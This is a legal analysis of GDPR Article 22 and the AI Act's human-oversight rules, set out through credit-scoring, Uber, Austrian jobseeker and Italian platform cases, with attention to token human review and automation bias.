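Suppose 1,000 people with scores below the usual threshold apply to each of two banks, where an employee signs every decision. Bank A lends to 20 of them and Bank B lends to 400. Both banks refuse the rest, so Bank A departs from the score in 2% of these cases and Bank B in 40%.

| Who makes the score | Reading | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside agency | Wide | The score is an automated decision, and the employee's signature does not take the refusal outside Article 22 | The score is probably not a decision, and the refusals depend on how the employees work |
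| An outside agency | Narrow | The score is an automated decision, but the bank's own refusal may still be a human one if the employee really reviewed the case | Same as on the wide reading |
| The bank itself | Wide | The refusals are solely automated, despite the signature | The refusals depend on how the employees work |
| The bank itself | Narrow | SCHUFA does not apply, and the refusals depend on how the employees work | Same as on the wide reading |

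When an outside agency produces the score, both readings give the same result for the score itself. The agency makes an automated decision when it sends the score to Bank A, but probably not when it sends the same score to Bank B, and it may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with. The readings differ only on Bank A's own refusals, and they differ most if Bank A produces its own scores.

The percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose Bank A hides the score from its employees and they still refuse 970 of 1,000 such applicants, because most have too little income and too much debt. The score then explains few of the refusals, and the 2% departure rate mainly shows that the score and the employees agree. At Bank B, one hurried employee may have refused 200 people after looking only at the score. Those 200 have a strong claim that a machine decided their case, even though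 the bank departs from the score in 40% of cases overall.

The Court said that a low score "leads" to refusal "in almost all cases", which combines a claim about cause with a claim about frequency. Outsiders can sometimes find out how often low scores are followed by refusal, but usually only the bank knows why it refused a particular applicant. German and Austrian courts have since had to decide whether an applicant must prove the cause or the frequency.

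### The Dutch advice on selecting people for checks

Public authorities often use software to choose whom to investigate and leave the investigation to an official. In April 2024, the Dutch state secretary for taxation asked the national data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, whether this practice needed new legislation. Its reply of 10 October, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), summarises SCHUFA as a case in which a bank almost always follows the score, so the score is in effect decisive.

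The authority gave "decision" an equally broad meaning within government. Any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual counts, so the question is usually whether those consequences are significant. Unusually, the authority also placed human intervention between the machine's decision and its consequences, rather than between the application and the decision.

The tax administration's software runs every income tax return through a set of selection rules. A rule might be based on the assumption that people who own their first home often make mistakes. The authority examined three situations:

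- If no rule flags the return, the software issues the tax assessment with no human involved. This is a solely automated decision with legal effect. Dutch law permits it because the amount follows from the figures in the return and not from the profile, and general administrative law supplies the safeguards.
- If a rule flags the return, an official checks it by hand, including whether the assumption behind the rule is true of this taxpayer. The resulting assessment is normally outside Article 22.
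- Being flagged can also have effects of its own, apart from the assessment. Extra questions, a full check and a later assessment are not normally significant. Being flagged every year because of having been flagged once may be.

In the second situation, the official must know how the selection rule or algorithm works and understand how it shapes the final decision. The authority gives the example of a home visit. If in practice the computer alone determines whether officials visit someone, and the official handling the case does not know exactly how the algorithm works, the decision is solely automated and unlawful without a specific legal basis. WP251 requires competence to change a decision, but not knowledge of how the algorithm works.

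For risk selection in general, the authority set out five conditions under which a public body needs no special legislation. The body must examine and deal with the risk of discrimination beforehand, and check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway. Consequences may follow only after meaningful human involvement. The selection must not automatically have other significant effects, for example because the body stores the result or shares it with other agencies. The person must also be able to find out about the selection by the time the final decision arrives, although the law can restrict how much detail they get.

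This advice falls between the two readings of SCHUFA. The authority went beyond the narrow reading by applying the broad notion of a decision within a single public body, with no third party involved. But it also accepted that a well-informed official can keep the final assessment outside Article 22 even when software chose the case, which would be hard to justify under the strongest version of the wide reading. The authority had not investigated how the tax administration's officials work, so it did not say whether they met its condition.

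### What the agency has to explain

In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU made the right to an explanation depend on whether the score was a decision. It later addressed the content of that explanation in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

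An Austrian court had already found that the agency had neither given CK meaningful information about the logic involved nor properly explained why it couldn't. According to the CJEU's press release, the court enforcing that decision did not know what to require of the agency. The CJEU required a description of the procedure and principles actually applied. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, highlights that this description must let the person understand which of their personal data were used in the automated decision. The judgment, as quoted in *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, also requires the explanation to be concise and intelligible, so an agency cannot meet this duty with an explanation that only a statistician could follow.

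How much detail this requires is still disputed. Four months later, the higher regional court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg) held in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that an agency need not disclose its formula or source code. The agency had told the claimant what data it held and had graded the risk attached to each factor. For instance, it graded past payment problems as an above-average risk and use of credit as a well below-average one. The court considered this sufficient (paragraphs 73 to 75). With this information, someone can find a wrong entry but can't work out whether correcting it would have got them the loan.

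The CJEU's judgment in C-203/22 concerned the right to an explanation and set no standard for human review. Under that judgment, applicants are entitled to learn how the agency made the score only if a lender drew strongly on it, but the evidence of that is in the lender's files. The Nuremberg court also relied on this condition, holding that the claimant could not demand further details of the calculation because there was no proof of an automated decision (paragraph 68).

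### Who has to prove the reliance

German courts use the German text of the SCHUFA ruling, which is the authentic version because German was the language of the case. In that text, the test is whether the third party's decision *maßgeblich* depends on the score. The word is closer to "decisively" than to "strongly", which fits the phrase "determining role" in paragraph 50. A bank could draw strongly on a score as one of several weighty factors without the score being decisive.

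The regional court in Leipzig nevertheless took the generous view in May 2024 that an abstract danger of the recipient relying decisively on the score was enough. The OLG Nürnberg rejected this view in June 2025, in an order announcing that it intended to dismiss the appeal of a man with very poor scores. The agency had told credit institutions that he was a "very critical risk" and put his likelihood of meeting his obligations at 1.93% in one calculation and 3.92% in another. He argued from common experience that people with bad scores don't get credit.

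The court accepted that a poor score often makes a contract unlikely, but not that the score must therefore be the decisive reason for a refusal. The agency had also reported two payment defaults and an entry in the public register of debtors, and a bank would normally refuse credit because of those alone. Lenders also consider income and assets, which the agency does not know (paragraphs 19 to 27). The claimant had to prove that a lender had relied decisively on the score, and the agency did not have to help him, because it knew no more than he did about how its customers made their decisions.

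The CJEU had accepted a general finding about how banks behave, whereas the Nuremberg court demanded proof about particular refusals. The two approaches are compatible in principle, since the CJEU took its facts from the Wiesbaden court and set no rule of evidence. But the Nuremberg approach puts the whole risk of uncertainty on the applicant. The Nuremberg court replied that Article 22 also binds lenders, and that an agency may normally trust customers who have promised by contract not to rely exclusively on the score (paragraphs 31 and 32). However, an applicant who turns to the lender faces the problem that worried the CJEU in paragraph 63, which is that the lender generally cannot explain the score.

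The order is also fairly lenient about human review. The court said that a person's involvement must be more than a formality and that the person must have the information and competence to take responsibility for the decision. But it was enough, in the court's view, for that person to pick out implausible results and check those (paragraph 12). A bank employee who stops only the refusals that look odd, and never opens the other files, might pass this test but would have difficulty meeting the Dutch and Spanish guidance, which expects a reviewer to consider the relevant facts of each case.

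Munich's higher regional court took a similar line in its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025). According to the editors' summary, Article 22 does not protect people against merely being scored, and a claimant who wants to stop the scoring must show that a business relied at least decisively on the score in their own case. However, Logan reports in *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* that a man in Bremen won a case against SCHUFA after complaining that its automatic scoring had put him at a disadvantage.

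Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, has also required a concrete decision. In the mail-order case, the business had looked up a man's score in April 2019, and a poor score could lead it automatically to refuse payment by instalments or on account. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the score, and a lower court dismissed the agency's challenge because such scores were a decisive factor in how the business dealt with customers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment in June 2026 because nobody had established what the business had decided about this man or how the decision affected him, and the possibility that it had used the score was not enough.

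Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the same issue on 21 October 2026, in four cases brought by people who wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. It set aside all four judgments and sent the cases back to Dresden to be reheard, as *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (ntv, 2026) reported. According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), the right to more detail about the calculation depends on whether the score is decisive in a business's decision. Its headline presents the outcome as a victory for the data collectors. *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) is less one-sided, reporting that SCHUFA does not have to disclose anything more for now but that the court improved consumers' position on proof. Lower courts will therefore probably find it harder to dismiss a claim just because the applicant cannot see how the bank makes its decisions.

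The rulings attracted little attention, partly because SCHUFA was already replacing the scoring method at issue with one introduced on 17 March 2026. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, argues that dismissing them as outdated is a mistake and calls them a dangerous precedent. She is right at least that they are not outdated, because the legal test concerns what a bank does with the score, and a bank can follow the new score just as automatically.

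## How courts and authorities have judged actual review procedures

People who are refused credit usually cannot see what the lender's employees did with their score. In a few disputes, however, an organisation has had to tell a court what its reviewers did, and the court has had to decide whether they affected the decision. The most detailed of these cases began when Uber accused four drivers of fraud.

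### Uber's two reviewers

Uber blocked the four drivers from its Driver app and told each that the decision was final. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told one driver which behaviour had led to the decision, but its messages to the other three gave no specific details.

Uber first used software called ERAF to check for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. For example, a driver cancelling many rides within a short time may suggest "cancellation fraud" (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). Uber's risk team then investigated. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, internal protocols required employees to analyse other facts besides the software's signal, and two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

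As described, this procedure meets much of the WP251 test. Two people could each reject the software's flag, and they were instructed to consider more than the flag itself. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that there had been meaningful human intervention and refused the drivers' request for information about the algorithm.

But the District Court had not examined how the team worked. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, explain that Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description. Gellert and his colleagues thought the case "clear-cut", because a whole team had taken the decisions.

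On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. They now argued that there had been no meaningful human intervention, and Uber could not show that there had been. It did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. Uber also failed to make clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. In the court's words, as translated in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), Uber had not shown "much more than a purely symbolic act". (Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data, had backed the drivers.)

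Other circumstances counted against Uber. The risk team worked in Kraków, far from the drivers. The deactivation messages were very general, and Uber said in its privacy statement that it made automated decisions when deactivating users it had identified as fraudulent. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

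The reviewers' location in Kraków and Uber's vague letters are weak evidence of rubber-stamping, since an employee can read a file carefully from anywhere and a vague letter can follow a thorough investigation. The more serious problem was that Uber could not show what its two employees had done in any of the three cases. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated and in breach of Article 22, although it did not find that the employees had ignored the files.

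The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the court considered the interview enough to make actual human intervention plausible. The reviewers had still reached the result that the software pointed to, so agreeing with the software did not by itself make their review a token one. An interview can bring out facts that the software lacked, but it is not conclusive evidence of real review, since an employee can hold one after making up their mind.

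Because the fourth driver had been heard, Uber also did not have to explain its decision to that driver. As Metikoš (2023) points out in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, the court read the right to information about the logic of an automated decision as applying only to solely automated decisions. Uber had to tell the other three drivers which factors it had considered and roughly how much weight each had, and the court did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold everything. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and notes that Austria's data protection authority granted a request for information in such a case in 2020.

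In October 2023 a court imposed a €584,000 penalty on Uber for not fully complying with the judgment, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### Fares, rides and fraud scores

On the same day, the Court of Appeal ruled on requests for information from six other Uber drivers and from three drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company. It applied the same standard for human involvement in the Ola case, according to WageIndicator's summary. The two judgments are relevant here mainly for what they imply about decisions too small and frequent for anyone to review.

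In 2021 the District Court found that Uber's matching of passengers with drivers did not affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22. It took the same view of Ola's earnings profiles and Ola's system for detecting irregularities. Only Ola's automatic penalties and deductions for rides that its system marked as invalid met the threshold.

The Court of Appeal was less strict. It considered Uber's pricing system as a whole, because the system applies to every passenger and the successive fares determine a driver's income. It also ordered Ola to explain how it used earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores".

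A company can have two employees review a fraud case, but it can hardly have someone assess each fare before a passenger gets into the car. If many small decisions are significant when taken together, human review is no longer a practical way to avoid Article 22, and the company has to qualify for one of the exceptions. Stichting WIE International, a Dutch foundation, has since brought a collective action on this basis, alleging in its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention and that no exception applies. The claim covers people who have driven for Uber in seven countries since December 2020.

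### The fine of €824,990,000

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026. The fine is the second-largest yet under the GDPR, behind the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023, according to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The case came from France. A human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and the AP took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022. The AP objected to two practices:

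- Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers whom they suspected of fraud, for instance of taking detours to inflate a fare.
- They deactivated drivers with low customer ratings temporarily and, if the ratings stayed low, permanently.

The AP found both practices to be solely automated because of a "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Because it found no reviewer whose work it could assess, the AP did not rule on token review. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

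The fine and the 2023 judgment concern different stages of a similar process. When Uber's software suspected fraud, it could block a driver temporarily, and the risk team then decided whether to make the block permanent. The Court of Appeal examined the second stage and found too little evidence of real review. The AP's finding on fraud cases concerns the first stage, where software alone stopped the driver's income.

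Uber replied that its policies include human reviews and allow drivers to dispute a suspension. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not make them permanent without human review. None of this contradicts the AP's finding on the first stage, because a later review does not put a human into the original decision. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at these decisions first. The length of a suspension is relevant to a different condition of Article 22, whether the effect on the driver was significant.

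The AP and Uber disagree more directly about drivers with low ratings. The AP says computers sometimes deactivated these drivers permanently, while Uber says it has never automated permanent deactivation. Because the AP found no human involvement, it did not have to consider whether any involvement was meaningful. The judges may have to decide that question if Uber can prove on appeal that an employee took part.

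Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, and the AP has not published a total. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%.

Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. No court had issued a final decision when the European Data Protection Board published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* on 8 October 2026.

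### Austria's jobseeker scores

Austria's public employment service won a case in 2025 by showing that its advisers had a real part in the decision. The dispute began in 2020 over AMAS, a system that estimates jobseekers' chances of finding work.

AMAS uses data such as age group, gender, education, health impairments and care duties. According to Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), the system calculates how likely someone is to be employed for a certain number of days within a set period, and sorts people into groups with high, medium and low chances. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the lowest group could use 90–95% of the service's support measures but not its expensive specialised training.

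The service's guidelines told advisers to treat the score as a starting point, discuss it with the jobseeker and then make their own assessment. Advisers had to record when a jobseeker disagreed with them. The system takes no account of motivation, debts, addiction or housing, so a conversation could reveal much that the score had missed.

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021 unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority accepted that the guidelines gave advisers the final decision. But it considered the guidelines internal, with no binding force and no outside check, and could not rule out that some decisions would be based on the score alone. It also argued that consultations had become shorter, so advisers might adopt the score routinely.

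The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. In its view, the guidelines and training left the decision with the advisers. It declined to address the argument about short consultations, reasoning that whether the system was lawful was separate from whether the service made sure its staff used it lawfully.

That reasoning would make token review almost impossible to challenge. No manual includes an instruction to apply the machine's result routinely, so a court that looks only at the manual will miss the behaviour that the WP251 test is meant to catch.

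Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned the judgment on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling. In June 2026 the court recalled that it had relied on the SCHUFA test. The employment service ran AMAS and employed the advisers who used it, so the court was prepared to apply the test inside a single organisation. The narrow reading of SCHUFA would not allow this.

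The Federal Administrative Court then had to consider how far the score guided the advisers. On 1 September 2025 it again ruled for the employment service, finding that the advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". It relied on several features of the procedure:

- An adviser always interviewed the jobseeker before making the assessment.
- Training taught advisers to look for circumstances that the algorithm did not capture.
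- Advisers were allowed, and in some cases obliged, to depart from the score, and the system could not overwrite their corrections.
- They received an explanation of each classification and could ask a designated colleague in their office to check a doubtful one.
- Offices monitored how often advisers changed the score, so that managers could step in if someone accepted it routinely.

The data protection authority cited expert reports on automation bias. The court found that the training and controls adequately addressed this concern, and saw no indication that advisers would still treat the score as decisive.

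The court's findings are good evidence of how the employment service designed the procedure, but weaker evidence of what advisers do in routine work. The service had planned to make AMAS compulsory from January 2021 but never did, so the court had only the rules and a pilot to assess. An adviser with a full waiting room might behave differently from one in a pilot. Monitoring could reveal this after a full launch, but it would help only if managers acted on the results.

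Uber also instructed its reviewers, in written protocols, to consider other facts. The clearest difference is that the Austrian procedure included a conversation before every assessment, while Uber could show that it had held one only with the driver who lost. The employment service could also show what training its advisers received, whereas Uber did not make clear what its reviewers knew.

### Italian cases without a reviewer

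The Italian decisions on delivery platforms are closer to the AP's fine than to the Amsterdam judgment. In the summer of 2021, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, which runs Glovo's Italian deliveries, €2.6 million and Deliveroo's Italian business €2.5 million. Both companies used algorithms to manage riders, including to distribute orders. The Garante faulted both for failing to provide the Article 22(3) safeguards, including human intervention. It fined Foodinho another €5 million in November 2024, in a case that also covered the automatic deactivation of riders' accounts. In these cases, the missing human involvement was mainly the intervention that should have been available after a decision.

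Italian administrative courts have required more human involvement when the decision-maker is a public body. The education ministry had used an algorithm to place teachers, and it sent thousands to the wrong posts. In September 2019 the administrative court for Lazio held that software may have only a "merely auxiliary and instrumental role" in such a procedure, as Biber reports. The court did not rely on Article 22, so its reasoning does not carry over to a private company like Uber. In an Italian public body, though, an official who only signs the software's list would be giving the software more than the auxiliary role the court allowed.

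### Who has to prove that the review was real

The two Amsterdam courts judged the same procedure and disagreed largely because only the second required proof. A party to a Dutch civil case normally has to prove the facts it relies on. A strict application of that rule would have required the drivers to prove what two reviewers in Kraków, whom they did not know, had failed to do. But Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply with the regulation's principles.

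Lecture slides from Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden law professor's blog, raise the question of whether the Uber appeal judgment partly reversed the burden of proof. That description seems right, since the drivers still had to dispute Uber's account, but once they had, Uber had to support it with evidence that only Uber possessed.

In 2025 a Nuremberg court rejected a claim against a credit agency, leaving the burden of proof on the claimant. This is easier to reconcile with the Uber case than it looks, because the agency did not employ the bank staff who used its scores, whereas Uber employed its reviewers and wrote their protocols. It makes sense to expect the organisation that carried out a review to prove it, and on that view a bank defending its own refusals would bear the burden, as Uber did.

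In the Vienna case, by contrast, missing evidence about what advisers actually did helped the employment service. Once the service had proved that it had rules, training and controls, the court wanted some sign that advisers would disregard them. This may be reasonable for a system that has barely started, but if courts did the same for one that has run for years, a controller would benefit from keeping no records of what its reviewers do.

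After the 2021 judgments, the drivers' organisations complained that drivers had to show that a decision was automated before they could demand information about it (Computer Weekly, *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*). But drivers often need that information to show this. The general right to a copy of one's personal data helps because it does not depend on Article 22.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal could weaken that right. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to past cases, including Uber's. They concluded that an employer could resist an access request by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute and was not exercising data protection rights. The institute is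 linked to trade unions and has an interest in this debate, but the drivers in the Uber and Ola cases did use access requests partly to gather evidence about their employment status.

The table compares the evidence in the two cases that turned on a reviewer's real influence.

| Fact | Uber's fraud team, three drivers (2023) | Austrian employment service (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Records of reasons | General messages to the drivers, and no explanation of how the employees had influenced the outcome | Advisers had to explain their reasoning and record a jobseeker's disagreement |
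| Contact with the person | None shown; an interview decided the fourth driver's case in Uber's favour | An interview before every assessment |
| Training | Qualifications and knowledge unclear | Training on what the algorithm leaves out |
| Power to overrule | Two employees had to agree, but Uber did not show that they had enough authority and information | Advisers could change the score, and the system could not change it back |
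| Time | No reported finding | The authority objected to short consultations; the court declined to examine this in 2020 |
| Override rate | No figures on cases decided after talking to the driver | Offices monitored advisers' changes to the score |
| Who had to prove it | Uber, once the drivers disputed its account | The service had to show its rules and controls; the court then looked for signs that advisers would ignore them |
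| Outcome | Solely automated, in breach of Article 22 | Not solely automated |

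## What the AI Act requires of overseers and of those who design for them

The courts in the Uber and Austrian cases assessed how an organisation had set up its reviewers' work. Article 14 of the AI Act addresses an earlier stage, when a company designs the system the reviewers will use. The 2026 amendment postponed the article's application to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the bank's scoring software but did not change its wording, according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's website.

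The article covers only AI systems, which under the Act must infer from their input how to produce an output. A simple points table might not qualify. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) think it unlikely that SCHUFA's scoring does. Suppose the bank's software does qualify.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design must include "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so the requirement covers the screen on which the bank's employee reads a score.

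Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider has to plan for both the system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour".

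Token review arguably fits that definition. Suppose the software company sells its scores as advice for an employee who reads each application. If a bank's employees click through the queue without reading the applications, the bank is not using the software as the company intended, and it is foreseeable that people doing a repetitive task might work this way. The company could reply that a careless review is still a review, so the purpose has not changed. That reply is weak if the company's own instructions describe the employee's assessment as part of how the system works.

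Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In software sold to banks, for example, the provider could block a refusal letter until the employee has opened the application, or state in the instructions how many applications one person can properly read in a day. Unlike the block, the recommended limit works only if the bank follows it. Neither kind of measure takes priority under Article 14(3), but a provider that relied on instructions alone would have trouble justifying them as commensurate with a serious risk if an easy technical measure was available.

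Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". An employee could have each of these abilities and still approve everything:

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | An employee who still approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Knows that the software is unreliable for self-employed applicants, but does not open the files to see who is self-employed |
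| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Has heard of the bias and assumes that it affects other people |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Understands exactly what the score means and treats it as the answer |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Has a button for reversing a refusal and never sees a reason to press it |
| (e) | Intervene or stop the system safely | Would stop the software if it broke down, but a steady flow of plausible refusals does not look like a breakdown |

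Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, typically at a distance, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. No other part of Article 14 requires a human to check each result before anyone acts on it.

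The word "separately" suggests that the second person cannot simply countersign what the first has approved. But two people who both take the match at face value will make the same mistake, and Uber's requirement that two employees agree did not stop the court in Amsterdam from ruling against its decisions. The Act's two-person rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats two checks as disproportionate. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest.

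### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" that they may come to rely on the system's output automatically or too heavily. This is weaker than enabling them to resist the tendency, because an employee who understands automation bias may still confirm refusals without reading them.

Two details of the wording strengthen the duty. First, the provision uses the word "remain". A slide in an induction course could make employees aware of the bias on their first day, but that awareness has to last through months of working with software that is nearly always right. This seems to require some recurring measure, either in the interface or in the job. Second, the provision mentions automatic reliance as well as over-reliance. An employee who confirms a correct refusal without reading the file has relied on the software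 automatically, even without over-relying on it in that case. The provision therefore covers habitual confirmation even before it causes a mistake.

The other four abilities supply part of what is missing. Points (a) and (c) give the overseer the knowledge to recognise a doubtful result, and points (d) and (e) give the power to act on it. Point (d) applies "in any particular situation", so a system that only let the employee reject a whole day's scores at once would not satisfy it. But none of the five abilities gives the employee enough time to read a file or a reason to open it.

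The best argument for a duty that goes beyond awareness comes from Article 14(1). The five abilities are meant to implement the earlier paragraphs, the first of which requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". If ordinary, trained employees predictably approve the software's errors because of how the screen presents them, people cannot oversee it effectively, even if every screen warns about automation bias. Article 14 as a whole therefore requires a design that gives overseers a realistic chance of resisting the bias. It does not require them to succeed, because the provider's duty concerns what people can do with the system, not what a particular employee does.

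### What the deployer has to add

The bank has its own duty under Article 26(2) to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence and authority also appear in the Working Party's test for human involvement under the GDPR. Support is the least definite of the four requirements, but it most naturally covers things that a capable reviewer can lack, such as time for each file, a specialist to ask about a doubtful score, or a manager who does not punish disagreement.

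Article 26(1) also requires the bank to follow the provider's instructions for use. Article 26(3) leaves the bank free to organise its own resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider indicates. If the instructions require someone to read each application, the bank can hire more readers or process fewer applications, but it cannot skip the reading. If the instructions only recommend "appropriate human review", the bank has much more freedom. A provider that wants to sell to cost-conscious banks therefore has some incentive to keep its instructions vague.

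Deployers must also monitor how the system operates and keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. Both duties could expose token review. If the logs record when a file appeared on the screen and when the employee confirmed the refusal, they show the longest each review could have lasted. According to the European Commission's page on Article 26, however, banks and other financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law. This exception does not extend to the duty to assign competent overseers.

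Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. For now, the bank has only the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which the 2026 amendment weakened. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way, including awareness of its risks. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures "to support the development" of it, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

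The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, gives two reasons for the change: strict obligations would not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and they created extra compliance work, particularly for smaller companies. In return, the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

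The change from "ensure" to "support" is smaller than it looks because the old duty was already hedged, but it still matters for the bank's employee. A bank that offers a good course on automation bias can probably satisfy Article 4 even if the employee learns nothing from it. From December 2027, offering the course will not be enough if the bank has assigned that employee as an overseer, because Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary competence.

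### Why the Act names this one bias, and who has to deal with it

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although people who oversee machines make other systematic mistakes. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU provision that names any cognitive bias.

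Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain the Act's reference to automation bias, which was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. The European Parliament had warned in an opinion, citing experiments, that people may trust AI more than their own judgment, but the final preamble contains nothing as explicit. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore suggest that the legislature may have been willing to tolerate human error as long as it did not shift the power to decide from people to machines. For example, when an employee wrongly overrules a good score, a human has still made the decision.

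This fits the purpose of Article 14, since an overseer who distrusts the software too much is still overseeing it, unlike one who accepts everything. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it may also lead providers to design systems that nudge overseers towards rejecting results, for example by displaying doubts about reliability. If the software correctly recommends granting a loan and an over-suspicious employee refuses it, the applicant loses the loan just as if the software had wrongly recommended refusal.

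Their more serious criticism is that Article 14(4)(b) addresses only the provider, even though automation bias occurs among the deployer's staff. Research traces the bias to causes including tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, whether people have to answer for their decisions, and how the interface presents information. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the rest. The Act addresses the provider because it follows product-safety law, which focuses on whoever puts the product on the market.

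Laux and Ruschemeier propose to close the gap by reading Articles 14 and 26(2) together. If proper oversight under Article 14 includes awareness of automation bias, then the "necessary" competence and training under Article 26(2) must include it too, and the deployer must address the causes of that bias that it controls. One could object that the legislature mentioned automation bias in Article 14 and could have done the same in Article 26(2), but did not. Their reading is still better, because the competence necessary to oversee a system depends on what an overseer should be able to do under Article 14.

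The gap is harder to close for systems exempted from the high-risk class. Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that its system poses no significant risk if, for instance, it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed and is not meant to replace or influence that assessment "without proper human review". Software that flags a teacher's unusual grades could qualify. If the teacher accepts every suggested correction, the software is in effect setting the grades, but because the system is not high-risk, its provider has no duty under Article 14(4)(b) to address automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to check their safeguards against automation bias before claiming the exemption.

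### Whether anyone could prove a breach

A provider that breaches Article 14 faces a substantial fine. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that oversight has to be effective, so if automation bias occurs, that can itself be evidence that the provider or deployer failed. They therefore reject the argument, which a provider might make, that awareness of the bias is a state of mind and the provider only has to offer the means of awareness, perhaps a paragraph in the manual.

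Automation bias is hard to prove in a particular case. A single wrong approval is not enough, since attentive people also make mistakes. Re-enacting the review as an experiment would usually cost too much. Psychologists have no standard test for automation bias that courts could use, and they still dispute how well the best-known test for unconscious social bias predicts behaviour.

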